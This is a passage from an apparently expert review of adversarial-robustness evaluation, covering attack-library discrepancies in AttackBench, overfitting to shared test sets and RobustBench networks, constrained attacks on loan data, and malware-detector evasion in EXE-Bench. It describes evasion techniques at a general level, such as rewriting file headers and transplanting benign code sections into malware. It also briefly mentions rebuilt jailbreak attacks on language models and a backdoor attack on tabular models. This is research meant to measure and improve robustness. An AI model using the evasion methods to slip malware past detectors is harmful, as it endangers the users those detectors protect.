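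That failure is easy to spot because the benchmark sets no final cap on the size of the change, so a working attack should always succeed. Under ℓ2, PGD from the DeepRobust library fooled the last network in the table on only 9.5% of images, while PGD from the four other libraries tested fooled it on at least 99.9%. If a study reported results at only one fixed limit, a reader could mistake such a low success rate for evidence of a strong defence.

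Cinà and colleagues also found errors that stop attacks from running. One attack's original code crashes unless its first step has fooled the network on every image. A version of another attack fails on certain labels when it processes images in batches, and a third crashes because its code doesn't handle the ℓ1 limit. The experimenter notices errors like these, so they waste time but rarely mislead readers. An attack that runs normally but returns poor results is more dangerous.

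The shared network still matters, because changing the network can change a result as much as changing the code can. With the code held fixed, the original FAB scored 96.8% on the undefended CIFAR-10 network under ℓ2 but 1.4% on the one with obscured gradients. A fair comparison of two attacks needs the same checkpoint, images, perturbation limit and number of passes, and the older attack should run from its inventors' code or a version checked against it.

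### Weak points in the benchmark

Members of the team that built AttackBench helped invent several of the attacks it tests. Of these, σ-zero ranks first under ℓ0 on both datasets, FMN ranks second there, and DDN ranks first under ℓ2. Two of the team also wrote the AdvLib library, which does well in the results.

The rules may favour these attacks, which search directly for the smallest change and can use all 2,000 passes in one run. A fixed-limit attack has to divide the same passes among ten trials. The optimality measure also rewards small changes. The rules suit a researcher who wants to know how small a change can fool a network better than one who only wants to know how many images can be misclassified at 8/255.

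On the other hand, the leading attacks under ℓ1 and ℓ∞ were invented by others, and fixed-limit APGD does very well despite the search. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ2, it ties with DDN at 92.9%. The results also include poor scores for the team's own library. AdvLib's ℓ2 version of PGD gets only 29.4% on the adversarially trained network, compared with 94.9% for the TorchAttacks version. The code is public, so outsiders can check whether a different budget would change the ranking. The team's conflict of interest is a reason to distrust narrow wins by its own attacks, but it casts little doubt on the large gaps between two versions of APGD, an attack the team didn't invent.

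Cinà and colleagues report a total of 815 experiments, which is wrong or at least unexplained. Running 102 implementations on five CIFAR-10 networks makes 510 experiments, and running 35 on four ImageNet networks makes 140, for a total of 650. The version published in April 2025 at AAAI, an artificial-intelligence conference, repeats the same two figures and the total of 815. The discrepancy doesn't affect any individual score.

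A second inconsistency affects one of the headline results. The published text reports 36.2% for the original APGD on ImageNet under ℓ2, but the table of leading attacks groups it with AdvLib's version as giving similar results, at 95.9%. Under ℓ∞, the table lists only AdvLib's version, which is consistent with the text, so the 57.9-point gap between the two versions there is safer to cite than the 59.7-point gap under ℓ2.

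Some scores don't follow from the formula either. The TorchAttacks version of APGD apparently achieved nothing on the undefended network, so its local optimality should be about zero, yet its score in the detailed results is 66.0%. DeepRobust's PGD scores 67.6% with a success rate of only 9.5%. The benchmark's software may handle failed attacks differently from the definition. Readers should ignore the optimality of any implementation with a low success rate. The ART scores under ℓ1 are less affected, because that version succeeded on 98.8% of images on average.

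The formula also has a weakness, because the hardest image sets ε₀. Suppose one image in 10,000 in the earlier example needed a change of 20 instead of 10. The rectangle would double to 18 while the areas under the curves barely grew, and the tested attack's local optimality would rise from 0.8 to about 0.93. The attacks on that network would stay in the same order, but the gaps between them would look smaller.

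ImageNet scores are also harder to interpret because Cinà and colleagues, to save computing, left out implementations that had done badly on CIFAR-10. This would have excluded any attack that works poorly on small images but well on large ones, and it meant that the composite best attack was drawn from fewer implementations. Scores on the two datasets are therefore not directly comparable. On the project's website, Cinà and colleagues suggest that their findings could lead to a complete re-evaluation of the state of the art, because faulty evaluations may have inflated published results. They show that such inflation could easily happen, but establishing how often it did would require rerunning published comparisons with better baselines.

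### Repeating an attack result

Library versions of attacks are often closer to replications, in ACM's sense, than to reproductions. AttackBench shows that many people can use a library version for years without anyone checking that it performs like the original.

A detail was lost when the team restated its findings in *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025). The paper reports no new experiments and urges practitioners to audit attack code before relying on it, partly because European law now sets robustness requirements for high-risk AI systems. But it credits the 90.9% under ℓ1 to AdvLib, whereas the original paper credits it to the inventors' code. The detailed results for AdvLib's version average about 81%, so a reader who chose that library because of the later paper would get a weaker attack than expected.

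The same problem seems to arise outside image classification. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), which rebuilt published attacks on language models, attributes most of the shortfall in its hardest cases to implementation details, many of them defaults that the original papers don't state.

Randomness adds a smaller difference. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), which attacks closed commercial models that accept images, reports that success stayed within two or three points of the average across random seeds on the same image pairs. The three-point gap between the two imagined teams could therefore be due to chance, even if they had matched everything else. Fixing the seed doesn't always remove the variation. The instructions for *CatBack* (2025), an attack that plants a hidden trigger in models for tabular data, warn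 that results will differ slightly even then. Reporting the average and spread over several seeds is more informative than publishing one seed.

Releasing materials makes all these checks possible but doesn't ensure that two studies are comparable. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness research, rates a paper as fully reproducible if its code, data and settings are public. Both the original APGD and ART's version are public, and anyone can reproduce either result, yet their scores differ by 65 points under ℓ1.

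In some fields, researchers rarely release their models at all. *Adversarial Defense in Cybersecurity* (2025) reviewed 231 studies of security defences based on generative adversarial networks, which train one network to produce data and another to tell it from real data. Although 83% of the studies reported their training settings, only 16 released code and only two released a model or checkpoint. To test a new attack on almost any of these defences, an outsider has to rebuild the defence first.

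## Whether methods become fitted to the shared models

Researchers who develop attacks on the same few public networks may keep the ideas that happen to work on those networks and drop others that would have worked better elsewhere. This would be a case of benchmark overfitting, where gains on a much-used benchmark don't hold on new data, models or attacks. If such overfitting is common, the many past attacks that make a shared model trustworthy also bias tests of new attacks on it.

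A method can overfit to the test images, the target models or the standard attack, and each kind of overfitting has to be tested separately. An attack that succeeds on fresh images may still work on only one network, and a defence that withstands AutoAttack on fresh images may still fail against an attack its designers never ran.

### How far reuse of test images could mislead

CIFAR-10 has one test set of 10,000 images, which researchers have used for well over a decade. If they had fixed every method before looking at these images, heavy reuse would do little harm. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the chance that a method's accuracy on n images differs by more than ε from its accuracy on an endless supply of similar images. For k methods, the chance that at least one is off by that much is at most k times as large:

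$$P\left(\max_{i \le k} |\hat a_i - a_i| \ge \varepsilon\right) \le 2k\,e^{-2n\varepsilon^2},$$

where âᵢ is the measured accuracy of method i and aᵢ the true one. Setting the right-hand side to 5% gives

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(40k)}{2n}} .$$

With 10,000 images and 95% confidence, the largest error is about 1.4 percentage points for one method, 2.3 for 1,000 methods and 3.0 for a million. The number of images matters much more than the number of methods. With 1,000 images, which many attack studies use, the largest error for 1,000 methods is 7.3 points. The same calculation works for robust accuracy under a fixed attack, because each image still counts as right or wrong.

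Researchers read earlier scores before designing the next method. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) note in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* that a simple strategy of this kind can bias the result by up to the order of √(k/n), where k is the number of methods and n is the number of test images. For 1,000 methods and 10,000 images, that is about 30 percentage points, although the exact figure depends on the strategy.

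A researcher can produce a large error of this kind even with programs that only guess. Suppose 1,000 programs guess at random on 10,000 test images in two classes. The researcher sees only each program's score, and reverses the answers of every program that scores below 50%. The programs now average about 50.4% on these images. A majority vote of all 1,000 scores about 60%, because their tiny advantages add up, but it gets only about half of new images right. Nobody works quite like this, but a team that combines components because each one raised the test score is doing something similar.

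### What rebuilt test sets and competitions found

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets to see how much damage had occurred. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could, collecting 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. The accuracy of a wide range of existing networks fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet.

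The drop alone doesn't show overfitting, because the new images may be harder. Recht and colleagues split the difference between a network's error rates L on the old test set S and the new one S′ into three parts:

$$L_S - L_{S'} = \underbrace{(L_S - L_D)}_{\text{adaptivity}} + \underbrace{(L_D - L_{D'})}_{\text{distribution}} + \underbrace{(L_{D'} - L_{S'})}_{\text{sampling}} .$$

D and D′ are the hypothetical, unlimited pools of images from which the two sets came. The adaptivity gap comes from overfitting, the distribution gap from any systematic difference between the two pools, and the last gap from chance. With 10,000 images, chance accounts for only about one percentage point.

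Separating the other two gaps requires comparing a series of networks. Later designers had more past scores to learn from, so if overfitting caused the drop, the later and more accurate networks should have lost the most accuracy, but they lost the least. Each extra percentage point of accuracy on the old images went with about 1.7 extra points on the new ones for CIFAR-10 and about 1.1 for ImageNet. The networks' ranking hardly changed. Recht and colleagues also recovered nearly the original ImageNet accuracies by keeping only the easiest of their new images, which suggests that the drop occurred because the new images were harder.

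This experiment measured accuracy on unaltered images. Croce and colleagues measured robust accuracy by running AutoAttack on the new CIFAR-10 images, and found that networks with high robust accuracy on the old test set also had it on the new one. Their correlation covers networks with very different levels of robustness, so a point or two of inflation among the top networks could go unnoticed. With 2,000 images, the standard error of a robust accuracy near 50% is 1.1 points.

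Machine-learning competitions provide a cleaner test because they avoid the problem of harder images. Kaggle, the largest competition platform, randomly divides each test set into public and private parts. Contestants see their public scores throughout the competition but their private scores only at the end. A gap between the two scores suggests that contestants overfitted to the public part.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle competitions, each with at least 1,000 entries. In most, the two scores agreed closely. Even among the best-scoring tenth of entries, the gap was typically below one percentage point of accuracy. Five of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy had larger gaps, but one of these had a non-random data split, and the other four had very small test sets or data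 from very few people.

Roelofs and colleagues did find some signs of overfitting. They calculated how often a random division would produce a gap as large as the observed one. Large gaps were more common than chance would predict, and most common among the top tenth. The effect was real in some competitions but too small to change their overall conclusions. They suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum.

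A contestant can still deliberately exploit the public score. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a physics competition with almost 2,000 participants in which the team that led the public ranking came eighth in the final one. The team had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score, and its accuracy curve had a sharp peak on the public data that was missing on the private data.

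Later writers disagree about how much weight these cases deserve. The position paper *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) says it was a deep surprise that the 2019 studies found so little overfitting. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of 15 years of competitions, argues that contestants can easily overfit a public ranking. Its examples include the competitions with the largest gaps, so they show that serious overfitting can happen but not that it is typical. Some of the gaps may also come from data that the organisers did not divide at random, as in the 2019 outlier.

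Small test sets are the clearest danger. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) reports that by 2024 the organisers of the ARC Prize, an abstract-puzzle competition, had released about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks. Even if the contestants had fixed all their methods in advance, the formula above would allow an error of 25 points in at least one of those scores. The organisers acknowledged the risk.

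Mania and colleagues offer one reason why larger test sets have lasted so well. They compared 66 ImageNet classifiers in pairs and found that two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. Testing a second network that behaves almost identically to the first adds little chance of a lucky score. For methods fixed in advance, accounting for this similarity let them roughly quadruple the number of networks that one test set can safely evaluate. Another reason, given in *The Ladder* (2015) by Blum and Hardt, is that researchers mostly check whether they have beaten the previous best and ignore the other information in the scores.

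Anyone can download the CIFAR-10 test images with their labels and tune on them directly. Kaggle hides its test labels, so its competitions give less opportunity to overfit than everyday research does. Tests on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 set reflect everyday research more closely, and they also showed little overfitting. I expect attacks to overfit even less, because an attack runs a new search on every image. Only its few general settings, such as the step size and the choice of loss, can be fitted to the images its designers used.

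### Fitting an attack to a much-used network

Those same settings could easily come to suit one network. Suppose a team tries 20 variants of an attack that are equally good on average across all networks. On any one network, their success rates vary with a standard deviation of one point. The best variant on the team's chosen network will score about 1.9 points above average there, but its expected advantage on an unrelated network is zero. Testing on more images doesn't remove this gap, because the variant does work better on the chosen network.

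By 2021, researchers commonly tested new ℓ∞ attacks on two kinds of public network, those of Mądry and colleagues and those Zhang and colleagues trained with their TRADES method. Croce and colleagues warned that year that some attacks may already overfit to these defences, because there were only two networks per dataset and they had been evaluated so many times.

They supported this with the ranking of attacks on the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues. The best attack was only 0.03 percentage points ahead of the second, or three images out of 10,000, and the second was 0.04 points ahead of the third, or four images. Chance alone can produce such differences. When Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack with four random seeds on another CIFAR-10 network, the results had a standard deviation of 0.016 points, so the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.023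 points.

The tiny margins don't demonstrate overfitting, though, because the leading attacks may already find nearly every adversarial example on this network within the permitted changes. Even a much better attack could then gain only a few more images. Either way, researchers can no longer use this network to rank the best attacks, and a new record on it shows very little.

A claim that one attack is generally better than another covers many networks, so the number of networks tested limits how well a study can support it. Suppose the advantage of attack A over attack B varies across networks with a standard deviation of 3 points. Testing one network on 10,000 images would then leave an uncertainty of about 3.1 points in the average advantage. Using ten times as many images would reduce this only to 3.0, because almost all the uncertainty comes from not knowing how other networks behave.

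With M networks and plenty of images, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \tau\sqrt{\frac{1+(M-1)r}{M}},$$

where r is the correlation between the attack's advantages on any two of the networks. Ten unrelated networks (r = 0) bring it down to 0.95 points. If the networks are closely related, with r = 0.5, ten of them bring it down only to 2.2 points, about as far as two unrelated ones would. A thousand such networks would still leave 2.1 points.

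Nobody has measured r for the RobustBench collection, but there is reason to expect it to be high because the leading CIFAR-10 networks have much in common. Croce and colleagues also found that adversarial examples made for one robust network often fool others, which suggests that the networks share weaknesses. Similarity among networks helps a test set last, but it also makes a collection of them less informative about attacks.

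Cinà and colleagues' global optimality score reduces the risk of overfitting to a single target. But developers who tune their attacks to raise the average on the same five public CIFAR-10 targets can still overfit to those five as a group.

### A 2026 experiment with held-out networks

In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) come closest to directly testing whether methods become fitted to the shared models. Their team, which overlaps with the one behind AttackBench, combined several attacks into an ensemble meant to find the smallest harmful changes with a limited number of passes through the network. They built the ensemble on 17 robust networks and then tested it on 13 others.

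Their procedure starts with no attacks. Each step gives more passes to whichever attack in the pool raises average optimality most per additional pass. The procedure stops when the budget runs out or no increase raises average optimality. Scionis and colleagues recorded the ensembles at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes per image, separately for ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ limits.

The ensembles did slightly worse on the 13 held-out networks than on the other 17, as they would if the procedure had overfitted to those 17, but the gap in average optimality stayed below 0.4 percentage points for every limit and budget. The widest gap that can be checked from the published scores is under ℓ2 with 4,000 passes, where the average is 99.2% on the 17 networks and 98.8% on the held-out 13. ImageNet networks had lower scores and make up a larger share of the held-out group, which explains some of the difference.

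This is good evidence that a team can use one set of public networks to decide how to divide a budget among existing attacks, then apply that division to another set. It is much weaker evidence about overfitting in the design of attacks. The attacks in the pool already existed in some form, and their inventors had developed them on public robust networks, possibly including some of the 13. A network held out when the team divided the budget may therefore still have influenced how the attacks were designed.

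The two groups are also closely related. Seven of the 13 held-out networks came from the same paper or the same team's software library as a network for the same dataset among the 17. For example, a CIFAR-10 network by Rade and colleagues is in the held-out group, while its counterpart, trained for a different limit, is among the 17. Keeping all networks from one source in the same group would have made the test harder and more informative. High scores also limit how large a gap can appear, since an ensemble that reaches 99% of the best known result can't improve by more than one percentage point.

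No study published by October 2026 appears to have measured directly how far attacks have overfitted to widely used target models. Such a study could use the same logic as Recht and colleagues. It would measure the advantage of attacks from successive years over a fixed older attack, both on the network of Mądry and colleagues and on several networks trained since. If the advantage grew steadily on the old network but not on the newer ones, overfitting would be the likely cause. If it grew by similar amounts on both, the 2021 warning would look too pessimistic. Most of the code and weights needed are public.

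### When designers know the standard attack

Defences can overfit too, because their designers know which attack the ranking uses. A team can run AutoAttack on every version of a defence and keep the version that scores highest. The gain may come partly from real robustness and partly from quirks that make AutoAttack's four attacks fail.

Croce and colleagues anticipated this, which is partly why RobustBench accepts results from adaptive attacks. They based AutoAttack's reliability warning on a defence by Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2020), in which each layer of the network passes on only its strongest signals and sets the others to zero. Small changes to the image can alter which signals pass, so the gradient is a poor guide to the effect of larger changes.

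This defence's reported robust accuracy of 52.4% fell to 18.5% under AutoAttack, and to 7.4% when Square Attack, one of AutoAttack's four attacks, had 30 random starts. Square Attack uses no gradients, yet even with a single start it lowered accuracy by more than ten points beyond what the gradient attacks had achieved. This is suspicious because an attacker who knows the network's gradients has more information and should normally do better.

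AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points beyond the gradient attacks. In 2021, the defence by Xiao and colleagues was the only entry in the rankings that triggered it. The threshold is strict, at 20 images in 10,000, but the test detects only one symptom. If a defence makes both the gradient attacks and Square Attack fail, no warning appears. The test also can't show how far the true accuracy lies below the measured one. Finding that out takes a stronger attack.

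MeanSparse is a more recent example of a defence that suited the standard test. Adding this operation to a leading network raised its score under AutoAttack, but an adaptive attack erased the gain. Its designers need not have tuned it against AutoAttack, because ranking defences by score will select those that happen to suit the test even if every designer acts in good faith.

The results of Scionis and colleagues provide a partial check on how widespread the problem is among the better-known networks, because their ensembles were not part of the competition for places in RobustBench. Under the usual ℓ∞ limits, the largest ensemble did not bring robust accuracy more than 0.5 points below AutoAttack's figure on any of the 30 networks, and AutoAttack was stronger by 0.2 points on average on the held-out ones. So these networks' ℓ∞ scores don't seem to result from a weakness peculiar to AutoAttack.

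The ensembles used in this check under ℓ∞ contain only gradient attacks and rely heavily on a modified version of APGD, the attack that AutoAttack runs first. A defence that produces misleading gradients would probably appear more robust than it is in both tests, and Scionis and colleagues say that their method doesn't evaluate such defences faithfully.

AutoAttack did worse under ℓ2. On one ImageNet network trained to resist ℓ∞ changes, it left 20.3% of images correctly classified, while the largest ensemble left 15.5%. Scionis and colleagues suggest that attacks are near their best under ℓ∞ because researchers have concentrated on it. If so, the field's tools have become fitted to a type of attacker as well as to particular networks.

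Defences show the same pattern more strongly. The CIFAR-10 network that came first in their ℓ∞ ranking had 66.5% robust accuracy under AutoAttack with ℓ∞ changes but only 9.1% with ℓ1 changes. This isn't a hidden flaw, since nobody had claimed that the network would resist ℓ1 changes, but it means that first place in the ranking doesn't indicate general robustness.

### Remedies and their costs

Croce and colleagues recommend testing new attacks on several networks, which is the easiest remedy now that a model zoo exists. The main drawback is the computing time. In 2021, AutoAttack took 11.8 hours on one Tesla V100 graphics card to evaluate a robust WideResNet-28-10 for CIFAR-10, so ten such networks would have taken about five days. Newer hardware is faster, but the leading networks are also larger. Because related checkpoints add so little, a researcher with time to test six networks should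 choose ones with different architectures and training methods rather than the top six in the ranking.

A held-out network gives better protection, but a team that adjusts its attack after testing on one needs another for the next test. The team can reduce the number it needs by developing the attack on small or weak public models and saving the stronger ones for a single final test.

Public checkpoints can't be fully held out, because anyone who follows the field has seen results on the well-known ones. A newly trained network avoids this problem. Retraining with a known method but a new random initialization shows whether an attack depends on one set of weights. Changing the architecture or training method shows whether it depends on a whole family of networks, which is probably the greater danger. But changing the architecture or method takes more work, and the new network hasn't had the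 scrutiny that made the public ones attractive.

RobustBench could imitate Kaggle's private scores by testing new attacks on hidden networks. Some model owners already share their weights only with its maintainers, who could run the attacks and publish the results once. But the maintainers would have to run other people's code, and outsiders could not reproduce the results while the weights stayed secret. Repeated scores would also leak information about the hidden networks, as they do about hidden test images.

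Reporting a result for each network takes almost no extra work and shows differences that an average hides. An attack that lowers robust accuracy by one point on all ten networks has the same average effect as one that lowers it by ten points on a single network and has no effect on the other nine, but only the first is likely to be useful elsewhere. In AutoAdvExBench, Carlini and colleagues score an attacker on every defence and plot the whole distribution of results, which shows both the average effect and how many defences the attacker seriously weakened.

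Separate results for each network give a team more chances to find a flattering one. If two attacks are equally good, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run on each of ten unrelated networks, will show at least one difference about 40% of the time. Teams should name their main comparison in advance and publish all ten results, including those where the new attack did worse.

None of these measures deals with a defence that is fitted to the standard attack. That requires an adaptive attack, which takes expertise and time to design and is difficult to standardise. Adaptive attacks also make a ranking less even, because a defence that attracts a skilled attacker will lose points while a similar one that nobody attacks this way keeps its AutoAttack score. A reader comparing the two should check whether both have faced an adaptive attack, and give little weight to a small lead by the one that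 hasn't.

Croce and colleagues say they will replace AutoAttack if another standard attack consistently beats it with similar compute. A new standard would remove any advantage defences gained by being fitted to the old one, at least until designers adapted again. Old and new scores would also not be comparable until someone reran the whole ranking. At 11.8 hours each, the 63 entries in the 2021 ranking for CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ changes would take about 740 hours on one GPU, which a university group could manage. The maintainers could not rerun any entry whose owner never supplied the weights.

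## Whether results on public image models hold in other domains

Every network in RobustBench classifies images. A researcher who studies malware or credit scoring can download one in minutes, but attacks and defences that work on it may not work on a malware detector or a credit-scoring model. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that a good RobustBench score doesn't guarantee that a model is safe to deploy, because small pixel changes and common corruptions may not represent every realistic threat.

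Results carry over between similar sets of photographs. Croce and colleagues also ran AutoAttack on CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 but takes some images from another source. Networks that were more robust on CIFAR-10 tended to be more robust on CINIC-10 too. Loan records and computer programs differ from photographs in more basic ways.

### Records whose fields depend on one another

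An attacker can change one pixel of an image without changing any other. PGD relies on this when it pulls each value back into the permitted range separately. In a loan application, changing one field can require changing others.

Suppose a customer asks to borrow $10,000 over 36 months at 12% interest a year. The monthly instalment m follows from the amount A, the monthly interest rate r and the number of months n:

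$$m = \frac{A\,r}{1-(1+r)^{-n}} .$$

With r = 0.01, the instalment is $332.14. If the customer switches to 60 months, it must fall to $222.44. If the lender also calculates the instalment as a share of a monthly income of $4,000, that share must fall from 8.3% to 5.6%. An attack designed for images would adjust each field separately, perhaps to 37.1 months and an instalment of $340. No lender offers such a loan, and a simple check would reject the record before it reached the model. The customer also can't change the interest rate, because the lender sets it.

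Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *TabularBench*, measured how much such rules matter. They used five public datasets, covering loans, phishing addresses, botnet traffic, malware and survival in intensive care. Their attack comes from *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) and has two parts. The first follows the gradient, as PGD does, but pays a penalty for breaking rules. In outline, it looks for

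$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} \; L(x+\delta, y) - \lambda \sum_j v_j(x+\delta),$$

where vⱼ measures how badly the altered record breaks rule j, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The second part is a genetic search, which repeatedly combines and alters the most promising records and needs no gradient.

Simonetto and colleagues compared this attack with one that ignores the rules. They counted every invalid record as a failed attack, as if the lender had rejected it. The table shows the results on loans, where accuracy is the percentage of bad loans that the network correctly flags.

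| Network | No attack | Attack ignores the rules | Attack respects the rules | Adversarially trained, no attack | Adversarially trained, attack respects the rules |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| TabTransformer | 69.5 | 69.5 | 7.9 | 73.9 | 70.3 |
| RLN | 68.3 | 68.3 | 0.0 | 69.5 | 63.0 |
| TabNet | 67.4 | 67.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| VIME | 67.0 | 67.0 | 2.4 | 65.5 | 10.4 |
| STG | 66.4 | 66.4 | 53.6 | 15.6 | 12.1 |

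The attack that ignored the rules didn't lower the accuracy of any ordinary network. A researcher who used only that attack would rank TabTransformer first and STG last, but STG came first by more than 45 points when the attack followed the rules. Repeated runs of the attack differed by less than a point, but they apparently all used the same trained networks, so they don't show how much retraining would change the results.

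Ignoring the rules that make a record valid would exaggerate the danger of an attack if researchers counted invalid records as successes, and hide it if they counted them as failures. A study of attacks on records therefore needs to state how it treats invalid ones.

Adversarial training sometimes narrows the gap between attacks that ignore the domain's rules and attacks that follow them. On phishing addresses, an ordinary RLN network had 90.1% accuracy under the attack that ignored the rules and 10.8% under the one that followed them. With adversarial training, the RLN network's accuracy was 56.6% and 56.2%. The gap remained large for the adversarially trained VIME network for loans, which kept its full 65.5% accuracy under the first attack but fell to 10.4% under the second.

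Researchers also need to know the rules. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) proposes learning them from data when nobody has written them down. But a learned rule may describe only past customers, and would then exclude unusual but valid applications that a real attacker could submit.

### Programs that must still run

An attacker can edit an image classifier's input directly. But many malware detectors receive features calculated from a program, such as the list of functions it imports, so the attacker has to edit the program, which must still run and do its harm. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) points out that some combinations of features cannot be reached by editing a program. An attack that alters the features directly may therefore find examples that no program could produce.

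On Android, attackers commonly solve this by cutting self-contained pieces of code out of harmless apps and transplanting them into malware. *REPLICANT* (2026) explains that attackers record which features each piece adds, so they only have to decide which pieces to use. Searching for a combination of pieces has little in common with PGD, which takes small steps along a gradient.

The attacker may also have no access to the detector's weights. RobustBench assumes that the attacker knows everything about the network, which makes sense for measuring the worst case. But a ranking of gradient-based attacks is little help to someone who can only submit programs and read the detector's scores.

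In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) compared how well 30 Windows malware detectors withstood attackers of this second kind. They trained every detector on the same set of about 600,000 programs from 2017 or earlier, and tested its robustness on 5,000 others. Each attack could query a detector up to 500 times, creating ten variants of the program per round and using the scores to guide the next round. Some attacks rewrote an old file header that Windows keeps only for compatibility, and others inserted new bytes after the headers. The attacks that added the most data copied in whole sections from harmless programs, making the file as much as several megabytes larger.

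Ponte and colleagues plotted the detection rate against the number of bytes changed and took the area under the curve, scaled between 0 and 1. They adapted this measure from AttackBench, whose team overlaps with theirs. The table gives this area for six detectors, alongside each detector's F1 score on programs from two periods. F1 combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

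| Detector | How it works | F1, same period as training | F1, 2019–2022 | Robustness |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| EMBER GBDT | Decision trees on features chosen by experts | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| BBDnn | Neural network on the first 100 KB | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| BBDnn, random masking | Votes over randomly masked copies | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| BBDnn, fixed chunks | Votes over separate pieces of the file | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
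| MalConv | Neural network on the first 2 MB | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| ResNet18 | Treats the file as a grey picture | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.01 |

The most robust detector is tree-based and would not qualify for RobustBench, which excludes models whose gradient is zero almost everywhere. A decision tree has such a gradient because its output changes in steps. ResNet18 belongs to a family that RobustBench includes, but even the weakest attacks broke it here. Ponte and colleagues explain that folding a file into rows of pixels places unrelated bytes next to each other, so the image has no useful spatial structure.

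The two voting methods come from image research, where they guarantee that small changes can't alter the answer. Ponte and colleagues tested them only on altered programs made for other detectors, because attacking them directly would have taken too much computation. Even on this easier test, the methods lowered the robustness score on BBDnn. The researchers suggest that sections copied from harmless programs may fill many of the pieces and outvote the rest. The guarantee still holds, since it covers only small changes, but it is less useful against an attacker who can add megabytes.

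On another network, AvastConv, the voting methods appeared to raise robustness from 0.01 to as much as 0.19. Some or all of that gain may come from the easier test. BBDnn's high score may also overstate its robustness, because much of the inserted content probably fell beyond the first 100 KB of the file, which is all BBDnn reads. An attacker who knew this could put the content nearer the start.

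Malware also changes over time, unlike CIFAR-10 photographs. MalConv almost matched the best detector on programs from its own period, but its F1 score fell from 0.99 to 0.52 on later ones. An old malware checkpoint may therefore be a poor stand-in for a detector anyone would use today, even if many attacks have been tried on it.

### Is the pixel limit realistic even for images?

The usual limit on the size of an attack's changes suits text and driving no better than it suits malware. An attacker can't change a word by 3%, only replace it, and the sentence has to keep its meaning. A sticker on a road sign changes a few pixels by a large amount. Croce and colleagues list such patches as a possible addition to RobustBench. Even with photographs, Dunn and colleagues made visible changes to objects and apparently exposed faults that pixel attacks miss.

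Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, argue that the limit of 8/255 is unrealistically large even for images, because a simple detector nearly always detects changes of that size. If the detector blocks an attacker's images, the attack fails even if the classifier would have misclassified them.

They trained an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and CelebaHQ, a set of celebrity faces that the network classified by hair colour. They shrank the ImageNet pictures and the faces to three sizes. They then attacked the networks with AutoAttack and five other methods, including FGSM, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack, and used 1,500 images per attack to evaluate detection.

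Their detector uses the Fourier transform, which describes an image by how quickly its values vary from place to place. Altered images have a characteristic pattern in the transform, even when the changes look random to the eye. A simple classifier, such as a random forest (many decision trees that vote), learns to recognise this pattern. One version examines only the image, and the other examines the signals inside the attacked network.

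Lorenz and colleagues multiply the share of images on which the attack fools the network by the share of altered images that the detector misses:

$$\text{success under detection} = \text{attack success rate} \times \text{miss rate}.$$

The table gives this figure in percent for the random forest that examines the network's internal signals.

| Images | AutoAttack, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 | Carlini–Wagner |
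|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.3 | 15.1 | 40.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.0 | 11.7 | 55.0 |
| ImageNet, 32 pixels wide | 0.3 | 4.0 | 51.3 |
| ImageNet, 64 pixels wide | 0.0 | 3.0 | 58.3 |
| ImageNet, 128 pixels wide | 0.3 | 1.0 | 53.3 |
| Faces, 32 pixels wide | 9.7 | 31.9 | 40.7 |
| Faces, 64 pixels wide | 0.0 | 31.5 | 57.0 |
| Faces, 128 pixels wide | 0.0 | 7.7 | 51.0 |

AutoAttack at 8/255 fooled the network on every image, but the detector caught at least 99.7% of the altered images on seven of the eight datasets and 90.3% on the eighth. The detector did little better than guessing against Carlini–Wagner, which looks for the smallest change that fools the network. It also missed at most 0.3% of the ImageNet attacks at 4/255, the smaller limit that RobustBench uses for ImageNet.

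Lorenz and colleagues also warn that results on small images may not hold on larger ones. With the detector that examines only the image, AutoAttack's success on ImageNet at 8/255 fell from 11.0% at 32 pixels to 0.7% at 128.

These figures leave out the detector's false alarms. Its published scores imply that it flagged about 6% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, assuming equal numbers of altered and unaltered test images. If one image in a thousand were an attack, the detector would raise more than 60 false alarms for each correct one.

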